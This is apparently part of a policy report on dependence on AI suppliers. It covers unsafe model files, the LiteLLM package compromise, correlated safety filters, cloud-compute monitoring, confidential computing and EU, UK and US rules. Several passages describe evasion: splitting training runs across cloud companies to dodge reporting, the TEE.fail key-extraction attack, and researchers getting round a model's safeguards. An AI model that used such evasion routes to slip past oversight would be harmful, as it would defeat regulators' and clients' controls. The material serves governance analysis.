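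One flagged model, which classifies sentiment, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Developers had trained 24 other models from it, and only four of these used a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the recurring code patterns they extracted that developers had verified where a model came from or removed unsafe code.

A flag does not prove that anyone has attacked a client, and a project may name a model without loading it. The model that appears most often is one that Hugging Face made for testing. Still, copies of flagged models end up in products whose users never see the warning, which stays on the model's original page.

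LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application call many providers' models through one interface, so a software company might use it to stay connected to a second supplier. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attack began with a compromised security scanner that the project used to check its own code. A software company that had opened an account with a second model provider to be safer could have lost the keys to both accounts at once.

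#### The case for a widely used tool

The public package index withdrew the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours. This supports the main argument for shared tools, which is that a larger group of users notices faults sooner and can pay for better testing and repair. The same malicious code in an obscure library might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

Better testing can outweigh the lack of a second tool. In the earlier example, two filters that each missed 5 per cent of dangerous answers, with β = 0.3, together missed 1.6 per cent. If wide use paid for enough testing to cut a single filter's misses to 1.5 per cent, the hospital would be slightly safer with that filter alone, and would probably block fewer innocent questions.

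The drawback is that the remaining failures affect everyone at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use separate filters, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, five hospitals a year have a fault. If they all share one better filter with a 2 per cent chance, the average falls to two, but in most years no hospital has a fault, and about once in 50 years all 100 do. One repair may fix them all, but until it arrives no hospital can turn to a neighbour whose filter still works.

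### Testing whether a second filter helps

The most useful evidence is how the new filter performs on the dangerous answers that the existing one misses. If the existing filter misses 5 per cent, a test with 2,000 dangerous answers will give about 100 misses. A new filter with the same failure rate would miss about five of those 100 if its errors were independent, and about 32 if β = 0.3. If it missed all 100, it would add nothing. If it missed 32, the 95 per cent range for the true rate would be about 24 to 42 per cent, which is enough to show that the filters are far from independent but that the second one still helps.

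A single hospital would struggle to collect 2,000 dangerous answers, but a group of hospitals could share the work. Clinicians could write the answers and send them straight to the filters, so nobody would have to trick a model into producing them. People should decide which answers are dangerous, because a model may miss the same ones the filters miss. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the correct labels hardly altered their estimate of the correlation, but a model's marking mistakes are unlikely to be random.

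The test should include new kinds of danger as well as familiar ones, since both suppliers may have trained their filters on the same public examples. Jo and colleagues recommend using varied questions and checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions about difficulty. The hospital should also repeat the test when either supplier updates its filter, because the update could leave both filters using the same underlying model.

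Finally, the hospital should compare the pair with the best single filter available at the same price, and count how many more harmless questions the pair blocks. If the new filter catches 68 of the 100 missed dangers but doubles the number of harmless questions that go unanswered, the hospital might do better to pay a pharmacist to review doubtful answers.

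## How chip and cloud suppliers affect safety

Two safety filters from different companies can fail at the same time if both run on one cloud company's computers. The cloud company rarely decides what a hospital's chatbot may say, but it can refuse a client, switch off a machine, or have an outage that stops several of the hospital's suppliers at once. It could also help catch dangerous uses of AI, but only from the activity it can see.

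### What a cloud company can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and privacy policies to work out what cloud companies know about clients who rent their computers.

| Information | What the cloud company can learn | Can a client disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Names, billing address, card details, where users log in | Often, with false details |
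| Volume | Which chips the client rents and for how long | Hardly at all, since the bill depends on it |
| Machine activity | Power use, network traffic, how busy the chips are | Partly, but the work usually runs more slowly |
| Content | Normally nothing about the code, the data or their purpose | No need |

If the hospital's software company ran an open-weight model on rented machines, the cloud company would see that some chips were busiest in the evening. It could not tell whether patients were asking about ibuprofen or students were asking about essays, or notice that someone had removed the model's safeguards.

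A hosted model service is different, because the cloud company's own software handles all the questions clients send. The company could technically read them, and only its contracts and internal rules limit whether it does. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their analysis and concentrate on clients who rent enough computers to train a leading model.

A cloud company can sometimes tell from the amount of computing a client rents that the client could not have carried out a training run large enough to report. The most operations a client can perform is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's operations per second and the number of seconds rented. Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, the main threshold in a 2023 US executive order. A client that rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, can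 perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the cloud company can rule out a reportable run without inspecting any code. With 20,000 chips, the maximum is 1.6 × 10^26, so a reportable run is possible. If those chips ran at only 40 per cent of capacity, the client performed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but the cloud company would need its activity records to show this.

A client could evade this check by splitting a training run between two cloud companies, much as criminals split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to report in a standard form, so that regulators can add up the figures.

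It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with little traffic to the internet, while answering users' questions produces a more uneven pattern. In one set of experiments, software using such patterns identified the type of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each flag goes to a regulator. If 20 of 10,000 large jobs were unreported training runs, software with 95 per cent accuracy would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. It would be more sensible for the cloud company to ask the client about a flagged job before reporting it.

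### Checking customers and enforcing rules

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect models from theft, record how much computing each client uses, verify clients' identities and statements about their work, and cut off clients who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering. Few cloud companies can host the training of a leading model, so a government would need to supervise only a few. The checks would apply only to the largest users, so they would hardly affect a smaller client such as a hospital.

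The proposal has some difficulties. Governments could misuse the records, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Many of the largest cloud companies, including Google, also develop models, so they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's use of its own computers, but somebody else would then have to check the cloud company. The scheme would also miss small-scale misuse. A cloud company can close an account, but it cannot block a particular model without looking at the client's code or data.

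US law has since moved away from the proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. At the end of that year, the Commerce Department had still not finalised a rule, proposed in January 2024, requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign clients. But in May 2025 the department warned that a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a client in a country such as China will use advanced chips to train a model for weapons or military intelligence. This gives cloud companies a reason to ask questions, but it may also discourage them from learning too much about their clients' plans.

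A 2025 case shows that a cloud company can cut off services to a client but may know little about how the client uses them. In August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it investigated without reading the client's data. Its business records, including figures for storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services, supported parts of the report. Microsoft already had records of volume and location, but it learned what they might mean only from the journalists' reporting. In September, it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

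### A model bought through a cloud

Many clients reach a model through a cloud company without renting any computers themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg report on Anthropic's prospectus, puts the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through those three companies at 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Revenue for the half-year was $16.29 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through them. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) applies the 48 per cent figure to January to September, apparently by mistake. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) explains that the first prospectus covered only six months, and Anthropic added the nine-month results on 2 November, after ITPro's article.

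The hospital's software company might buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. The chatbot could look the same to patients, but the choice would change which company is responsible for some parts of it.

| | Bought from Anthropic | Bought through Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Anthropic | Amazon, which keeps a fee |
| Terms | Anthropic's | Amazon's, plus Anthropic's rules on use |
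| Filters | Anthropic's classifiers | The same, plus Amazon's if the client adds them |
| Records that Anthropic requires for its strongest models | Anthropic normally holds them | Amazon normally holds them |
| First contact for support | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Who can stop the service | Anthropic | Amazon or Anthropic |

Buying AI models through a cloud supplier has practical advantages. A software company that already stores hospital data with Amazon can use the same account controls and may not need to negotiate a new contract. Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, can also copy clients' requests and answers to their own storage, but clients have to turn this on.

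The drawback is that problems can take longer to fix. Suppose the chatbot starts telling patients on blood thinners that ibuprofen is safe. The software company has to check its own instructions and any optional filters, Amazon has to check the service, and Anthropic has to check the model. If the software company and Amazon each take two working days before passing the complaint on, Anthropic starts work on the fifth working day. Even then, Amazon may hold the records that Anthropic needs. The software company could save time by including request numbers and regions in its logs, and by agreeing in advance who may share them. The hospital should take the chatbot offline, or at least block questions about drugs, before anyone finds the cause.

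Clients also depend on the relationship between the two suppliers. Charles Radclyffe, head of the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that clients should ask AI suppliers about their own critical dependencies and what would happen if a key commercial relationship changed. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, thought these questions were reasonable but would trust his own monitoring and the use of several suppliers more than the answers.

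### Amazon's combined roles

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the large cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon holds close to 11 per cent of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), a stake worth about $159 billion at the November listing price. Bloomberg had earlier calculated the stake at about 9 per cent. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon also sells its own models.

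Amazon's shares give it little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, and the founders control just over half of the other votes. Amazon's influence is more likely to come from its chips and sales network. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and hurt its access to computing. If capacity ran short, Amazon would have to choose whether to prioritise Claude or its own models, and a hospital using Claude would notice only that answers were slow. There is no public evidence that Amazon has favoured its own models.

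These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests when its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, a finding that reportedly prompted the US order of June 2026. Amazon stood to lose from the order as an investor and reseller, but might have gained as a competitor. It had booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and its Bedrock clients lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. The public record does not show that either interest influenced the researchers or anyone who passed on their findings. Some of the reporting is also connected to Amazon. *Fable's Return and Fallout* discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes it, sits on Amazon's board.

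A responsible supplier should report a real weakness, and most clients have nobody who could have found this one. Outsiders could better judge whether Amazon is acting fairly if it published how it tests models and when it tells developers or governments about weaknesses, and if it applied the same rules to its own models.

Anthropic reduces its dependence on Amazon by also using Google and Microsoft, but both also invest in Anthropic and compete with it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside the listing. Such ties are common. Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025) reports that Britain's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google,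 Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The authority worried that companies with critical inputs might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition, but it had taken no formal action by December 2025.

The combined roles have some benefits for clients, because a cloud company with a large stake in Anthropic has good reason to keep Claude secure and available. But it has less reason to tell clients when a rival's model would be safer, so the hospital should get that advice from somebody else.

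### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A client that wants to avoid hosted models will probably download an open-weight one from Hugging Face, which holds more than three million models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The leading maker of AI chips would then own a main distributor of the models that run on them.

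Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep accepting models from every developer, support rival chips and cloud companies, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could keep the site open to everyone but make models run fastest on its own chips, which these promises do not settle. Rival chip designers, who use Hugging Face to test and tune their products, may also be less willing to rely on it.

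Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise. Much of Hugging Face's value comes from bringing different parts of the AI community together, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. If rivals and their users left, Nvidia would own a less useful site. But a blog post is weaker protection than a binding condition from a regulator. The post's author, Huang, left Nvidia in November, according to a CBS report republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

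The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine for large mergers and are not evidence of wrongdoing. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia made a similar promise of open access then, and its treatment of SchedMD's users may be the best early evidence of how it will treat Hugging Face's.

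The purchase could improve safety. Nvidia says its engineers will help with the site's safety and model evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that a security company has flagged as unsafe, and a rich owner could pay for better scanning and warn developers whose products contain those models. A hospital that relies on an open-weight backup should still keep its own copy and record the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then restore the model it tested without depending on Hugging Face's next owner.

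### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data while a computer stores or sends it. To process a patient's question, however, the machine has to decrypt it, and someone with enough control over the machine could read it then. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in the machine's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. The client checks that part before sending anything:

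1. The client sends the machine a random number.
2. The chip computes hashes of the firmware (its built-in software) and of the programs that have loaded.
3. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the hashes with those of the version it approved.
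5. If everything matches, the client sends its data, encrypted so that only the protected part can read it.

The random number stops a dishonest cloud company from replaying an old report. A model usually runs on both a processor and an accelerator, so the client may need reports from two manufacturers.

The same method could show whether the service still runs the model the hospital approved, which the hospital cannot establish by testing. If the report includes a hash of the model's parameters, any change to the parameters will change the hash. But the provider would have to publish the correct hash and design the service so that the report covers the filters too. Heim and colleagues suggest that clients could use confidential computing to prove facts about their work to a cloud company without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might prove that it had run a required safety test.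 Heim and colleagues say this use needs further development.

Clients who use confidential computing still have to trust the chip maker. The manufacturer creates or certifies the keys, writes the firmware and decides which versions count as secure. If it makes a mistake, or somebody steals a key, a false report can pass every check. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys that some Intel processors use to sign reports. They could then also undermine the protection on Nvidia's accelerators. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which outsiders rarely have but a cloud company's staff do.

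A valid report also shows only which software is running. If the approved model gives a dangerous answer about blood thinners, it will give the same answer inside a protected chip. If nobody outside can read the conversation, the provider also has to run its classifiers inside the protected part to detect misuse.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Virginia region disrupted many services, including Snapchat, Signal, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity. They all relied on AWS, directly or through another service, but otherwise had little in common.

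The fault began in the directory that tells programs where to find DynamoDB, an AWS database. AWS ran several copies of a program that updated the directory. One copy ran late and overwrote new entries with old ones. Another copy then deleted the old entries as out of date, which left no addresses. The database was intact, but programs could not find it. AWS restored the directory in about three hours. By then, other AWS systems that relied on the database, including the one that starts new servers, had fallen behind. AWS fully recovered nearly 15 hours after the fault began.

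Even if the hospital buys its chatbot, backup and log from three different companies, all three may stop together if they run in the Virginia region. If a region is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, a chatbot and backup that share it will both be down for about nine hours a year. Running them in separate regions that fail independently would cut the time when both are down at the same time to about half a minute a year. The real benefit is smaller because regions are not fully independent. During the outage, some AWS functions in other regions failed because they depended on Virginia.

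A partial outage can be more dangerous than a complete one. If the safety filter goes down while the model keeps working, the application must either withhold answers or send them unchecked. The hospital should find out which the application does, and should probably insist that it withhold answers to questions about drugs.

AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide, so its clients did not have to repair the directory themselves. A hospital running its own single machine on site would have avoided this outage, but might well have more outages overall.

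### Chip location and remote shutdown

Some US legislators want chips to report where they are, mainly to catch smuggling to China. A chip can do this by exchanging signed messages with a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Someone who stole the chip's signing key could still answer from another place.

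In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that clients could install to monitor their chips and estimate the chips' location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. A hospital could use Nvidia's software to confirm that its patients' data stayed in an agreed country, if its cloud company shared the results.

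Tracking a chip's location and shutting it down remotely are separate capabilities. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. It argued that hackers could exploit such a feature, which is a serious concern if the same chips run in thousands of hospitals. Supporters of hardware controls respond that without them, governments have few ways to stop dangerous uses of a chip once it has left the country.

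Suppliers don't need a kill switch to put pressure on clients. A chip maker can withhold new chips, repairs and software updates, which would weaken a machine the hospital owns over months or years. A cloud company can cut off a rented machine within minutes, because it controls the client's account and the building that houses the machine.

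## Laws that give clients rights against suppliers

Clients on standard terms cannot make a model provider explain its product or a cloud company keep serving them. Legislators can help by requiring suppliers to accept certain contract terms or by putting suppliers under a regulator's supervision. The European Union has done both, and its banks now have much stronger rights than most other clients.

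### A bank's credit tool under the EU AI Act

Suppose a European bank builds a tool that reads applications for personal loans and estimates whether each applicant will repay. The tool uses a general-purpose model through the model provider's API. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes assessing an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank is the *provider* of the AI system because it developed the tool and uses it under its own name, and it is also the *deployer* because its staff use the tool. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of the model.

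| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the model and its limits (Article 53, Annex XII) | Model provider | The bank | August 2025 |
| Supply test results on request (Article 53) | Model provider | Regulators | August 2025 |
| Test for severe risks and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most powerful models | Regulators | August 2025 |
| Agree in writing what help a supplier will give (Article 25) | The bank and its suppliers | Each other | December 2027 |
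| Manage risks, document and test the tool (Article 16) | The bank, as system provider | Regulators | December 2027 |
| Supervise the tool, keep logs, tell applicants about it (Article 26) | The bank, as deployer | Applicants and regulators | December 2027 |

The later dates result from amendments that took effect in July 2026. The reasons given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The starting date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 25 and 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (CMS, 2026), though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

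#### What the bank can demand now

For now, the bank's main right under the Act is to information about the model. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. This information is useful for connecting a model, but it would not show the bank how often the model misreads a self-employed applicant's income.

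The general rule in the European Commission's *Article 53* goes beyond the minimum. The information must give the bank a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own legal duties. The provider must also keep the information up to date, but it may protect its trade secrets and owes the full documentation, including evaluation results, only to regulators. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other companies have signed a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign. Under the code, signatories normally answer a client's request within 14 days.

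Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must test their models adversarially, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities, but they need not tell clients about those incidents. The European AI Office, which supervises such models, might therefore learn of a serious fault in the model behind the credit tool weeks before the bank did.

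Fine-tuning the model on old loan files would not normally make the bank responsible for it as a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuning does this only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the bank would have to use another 10^25 to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 50,000 loan files would need only a tiny fraction of that.

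#### What changes in December 2027

Article 25 comes closer to giving clients what standard contracts lack. If the bank had turned a finished product, such as an office assistant, into a credit tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the original supplier would have to help it comply. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, that help covers technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

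The supplier can avoid all of this by stating clearly in its terms that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence might be enough, and a cautious supplier has good reason to include it. The bank would then have to find another supplier or use the product against its terms and without the supplier's help.

A different paragraph of the law covers the bank that builds its own tool on a supplied model. The bank and the supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the bank needs in order to comply. The paragraph has no opt-out for suppliers that object to high-risk uses, but it does not oblige anyone to sell to the bank. It also sets no price, deadline or minimum amount of access, so a powerful supplier could offer an agreement that provides little help and leave the bank to accept it.

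The rule works poorly for open-weight models. It exempts free, open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so a bank that downloads such a model apparently still needs a written agreement with a developer it may never have contacted. Article 53 also exempts developers of open models from supplying the Annex XII information unless the model poses systemic risk. The bank could inspect the parameters but might have no right to documentation about the training data.

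If the bank bought a finished credit tool from a software company, that company would be the provider and would have to deal with the model supplier. The bank would keep the deployer's duties in Article 26. It would have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the tool and alert the software company if the tool became dangerous. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* would also require the bank to assess how the tool could affect applicants' fundamental rights before using it.

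#### Who enforces the Act

A bank in a dispute with its model provider may have to deal with two authorities, because national authorities supervise the bank's tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office supervises both only when the same corporate group makes them. Article 89 of the Act gives companies that build on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. Complaining is probably cheaper than suing, but it does not entitle the bank to compensation.

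The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since 2 August 2026, so enforcement of their duties has barely begun. Article 25's duties between suppliers and clients do not yet apply to credit tools. A bank negotiating today can cite Article 25 as a reason to settle terms early, but it cannot point to a supplier that has been penalised for ignoring it.

### Contract terms and supervision under DORA

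European banks can already get more from another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers financial firms' dependence on all kinds of technology. It requires banks to put certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. A supplier that refuses these terms cannot lawfully serve a bank, so even a small bank can tell suppliers that it has no choice but to insist on them.

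Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) lists the subjects that the contracts must cover, including incident notices, business continuity, the return of data, termination, audits and subcontractors. The strictest terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", whose failure would seriously damage the bank's business or its compliance with the law. A tool that decides most of its personal loans probably qualifies. The bank would then have to obtain:

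- measurable service levels, and notice of developments that could materially affect them
- the right to inspect and audit the supplier, in person or through an outside auditor
- the supplier's participation in the bank's security tests
- a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service after the contract ends.

The bank must also write and test an exit plan. If it needs 84 days to integrate, test and approve another model, as in the earlier switching example, it should ask for a transition period at least that long. Some standard terms allow only 30 days, which would leave it 54 days short. No transition period can help if a government makes it illegal to provide the service, as the American export-control order did with Fable 5.

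An audit right is also less useful if the auditor checks only passwords, backups and data centres. DORA covers the availability and security of the service, not the accuracy of its answers. The credit tool could run without interruption for a year while wrongly refusing loans to seasonal workers. The bank should therefore also negotiate access to test the model's behaviour, and agree with the provider on when it will announce a new version.

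#### The critical suppliers

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. Banks must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities used these to draw up the first list of critical suppliers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The registers help with the accountability horizon because each bank knows only about its own contracts, while a regulator who combines the registers can see, for example, that 60 banks rely on one supplier.

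The list has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It includes no company whose main business is AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to CNA's report *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026). The official who directs the joint oversight said AI companies were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. Several listed companies do sell models. If the bank uses Claude through AWS, supervisors oversee AWS directly but can reach Anthropic only as AWS's subcontractor.

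Supervision of critical suppliers involves annual risk analyses, regular reporting and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* puts the initial staff at about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per company. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The maximum is therefore about 0.5 per cent of annual turnover, or $500 million for a company with annual turnover of $100 billion.

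The supervisors mostly make recommendations, which a supplier may reject if it explains why. If the risk remains serious, national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The prospect of losing business puts pressure on the supplier, but such an order also forces banks to switch services urgently because their supplier would not cooperate.

There is still little evidence on how well DORA works. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026) reports that financial firms notified 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29 per cent of them caused by suppliers' failures. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients, transactions and other financial firms. That may reflect good preparation, but there are no comparable figures from before DORA. In late 2026, outages at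 Google Cloud and Microsoft, both already designated critical under DORA, still disrupted financial firms, one for hours and the other for a full day.

### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's Treasury began with a shorter list, designating European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties". None is a specialist AI company. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority started overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) mentions the October 2025 cloud outage among the events that led to the designations.

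These suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and client firms during a major incident. A British bank could therefore expect Microsoft to tell it directly about a major failure. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. The regulators do not approve the suppliers, and each bank remains responsible for its own checks and contingency plans.

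In Britain, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, generally on the regulators' recommendation, while in the EU the supervisors designate them. Ministers may be slower to designate a company whose investment they want to attract, but they can also act on dangers that do not yet appear in banks' contract records, such as many banks using the same model through different software companies.

Neither regime covers hospitals. An outage that closes a bank's app might also harm a hospital's patients, but financial supervisors have no mandate to protect them. A hospital can ask suppliers for DORA's terms, and a supplier that has already accepted them for banks can hardly say they are impossible to meet. The supplier can still refuse, because no law requires the hospital to insist on those terms.

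### The right to take data elsewhere

The EU's Data Act gives any client of a cloud service the right to switch suppliers, under rules that have applied since September 2025. The contract must let the client leave with at most two months' notice. The old supplier then normally has 30 days to help with the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The client gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 suppliers may charge only what the switch costs them, including for moving the data out, and from that date they may charge nothing. These limits remove the inflated transfer fees that Gambacorta and Shreeti described.

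The Act covers on-demand services that use shared computing resources. A hosted model very likely fits this definition, though the drafters were clearly thinking of ordinary cloud services. The Act entitles clients to export their inputs, outputs and the associated metadata, but not material protected as the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets.

| What the bank wants to move | Right to take it | Use with another model |
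|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Yes | Usually good after some rewriting |
| Logs of requests and answers | Yes, if the supplier still has them | Good for tests and records |
| Stored embeddings | Probably | None, unless the embedding model stays the same |
| Examples used for fine-tuning | Yes | Good for training again |
| Fine-tuned parameters | Probably not | None without the original base model |
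| Evaluation questions and results | Yes | The questions work, but the bank must repeat the tests |
| Supplier's safety scores | Doubtful | Little |

The rights work best for material that the bank could have copied anyway. A bank that chose zero data retention to protect its applicants has no logs to export, so it should keep its own. The bank cannot transfer its most expensive asset, the evidence that the tool treats applicants correctly, because that evidence concerns the old model. For infrastructure such as rented machines, the old supplier must help the client achieve similar results elsewhere. For most other services, it only has to provide open interfaces and export data in a usable format, but an open interface cannot make a different model give the same answers.

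Two months' notice plus 30 days is about 90 days, slightly more than the 84 in the switching example, so a bank that starts testing on the day it gives notice could finish in time. But these rights apply when the client wants to leave. If the supplier wants to end the service, the Data Act does not require it to continue, and the bank has to rely on the transition period it negotiated under DORA.

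### Audits for regulators and boards

American law gives clients fewer rights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law does not require an independent audit. It addresses catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a company could comply fully without publishing anything about errors in credit decisions. Companies must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can seek penalties.

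HB 3506, an Illinois bill introduced in 2025, proposed a firmer rule that would require developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. This would give clients some protection against a developer that quietly ignored its promises. The bank would learn less about its credit tool, because an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its protocol even if the protocol never mentioned lending.

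The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and create an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

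The accord aims partly to give customers more confidence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Yet the auditors report to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to show clients the results. The companies also did not agree on a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Even if two companies published their reports, the bank might be unable to compare them.

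A board that learns about a weak safeguard can order a repair that would help every client, including those that could not have understood the audit report. But the bank has to decide next week whether to use the model, so it needs to know which version the auditor tested, with which filters and on what tasks, and which faults remain. OpenAI already gives clients confidential copies of its security audits on request. The other signatories could likewise give clients a confidential summary of the accord's audits, at little cost and without publishing anything that would help attackers.

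The government's own reviews are no more accessible. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which federal agencies examine leading models before release. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Without the framework, a client cannot tell whether a reviewed model was released because officials found no serious problem or because they were testing for something unrelated to the client's work.

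### Whether clients can comply without their suppliers

Critics of the AI Act fairly object that the bank must answer for a tool whose main component it cannot inspect. The bank can meet some duties alone. It can train its staff, record its own traffic and run 10,000 old applications through the tool to see whether the tool refuses some groups more often. If the tool refuses 18 per cent of self-employed applicants and 12 per cent of similar applicants who are employees, the bank has found a possible problem. But it may need the provider's help to find out why the rates differ, and it may need the provider to warn it before a new version changes them.

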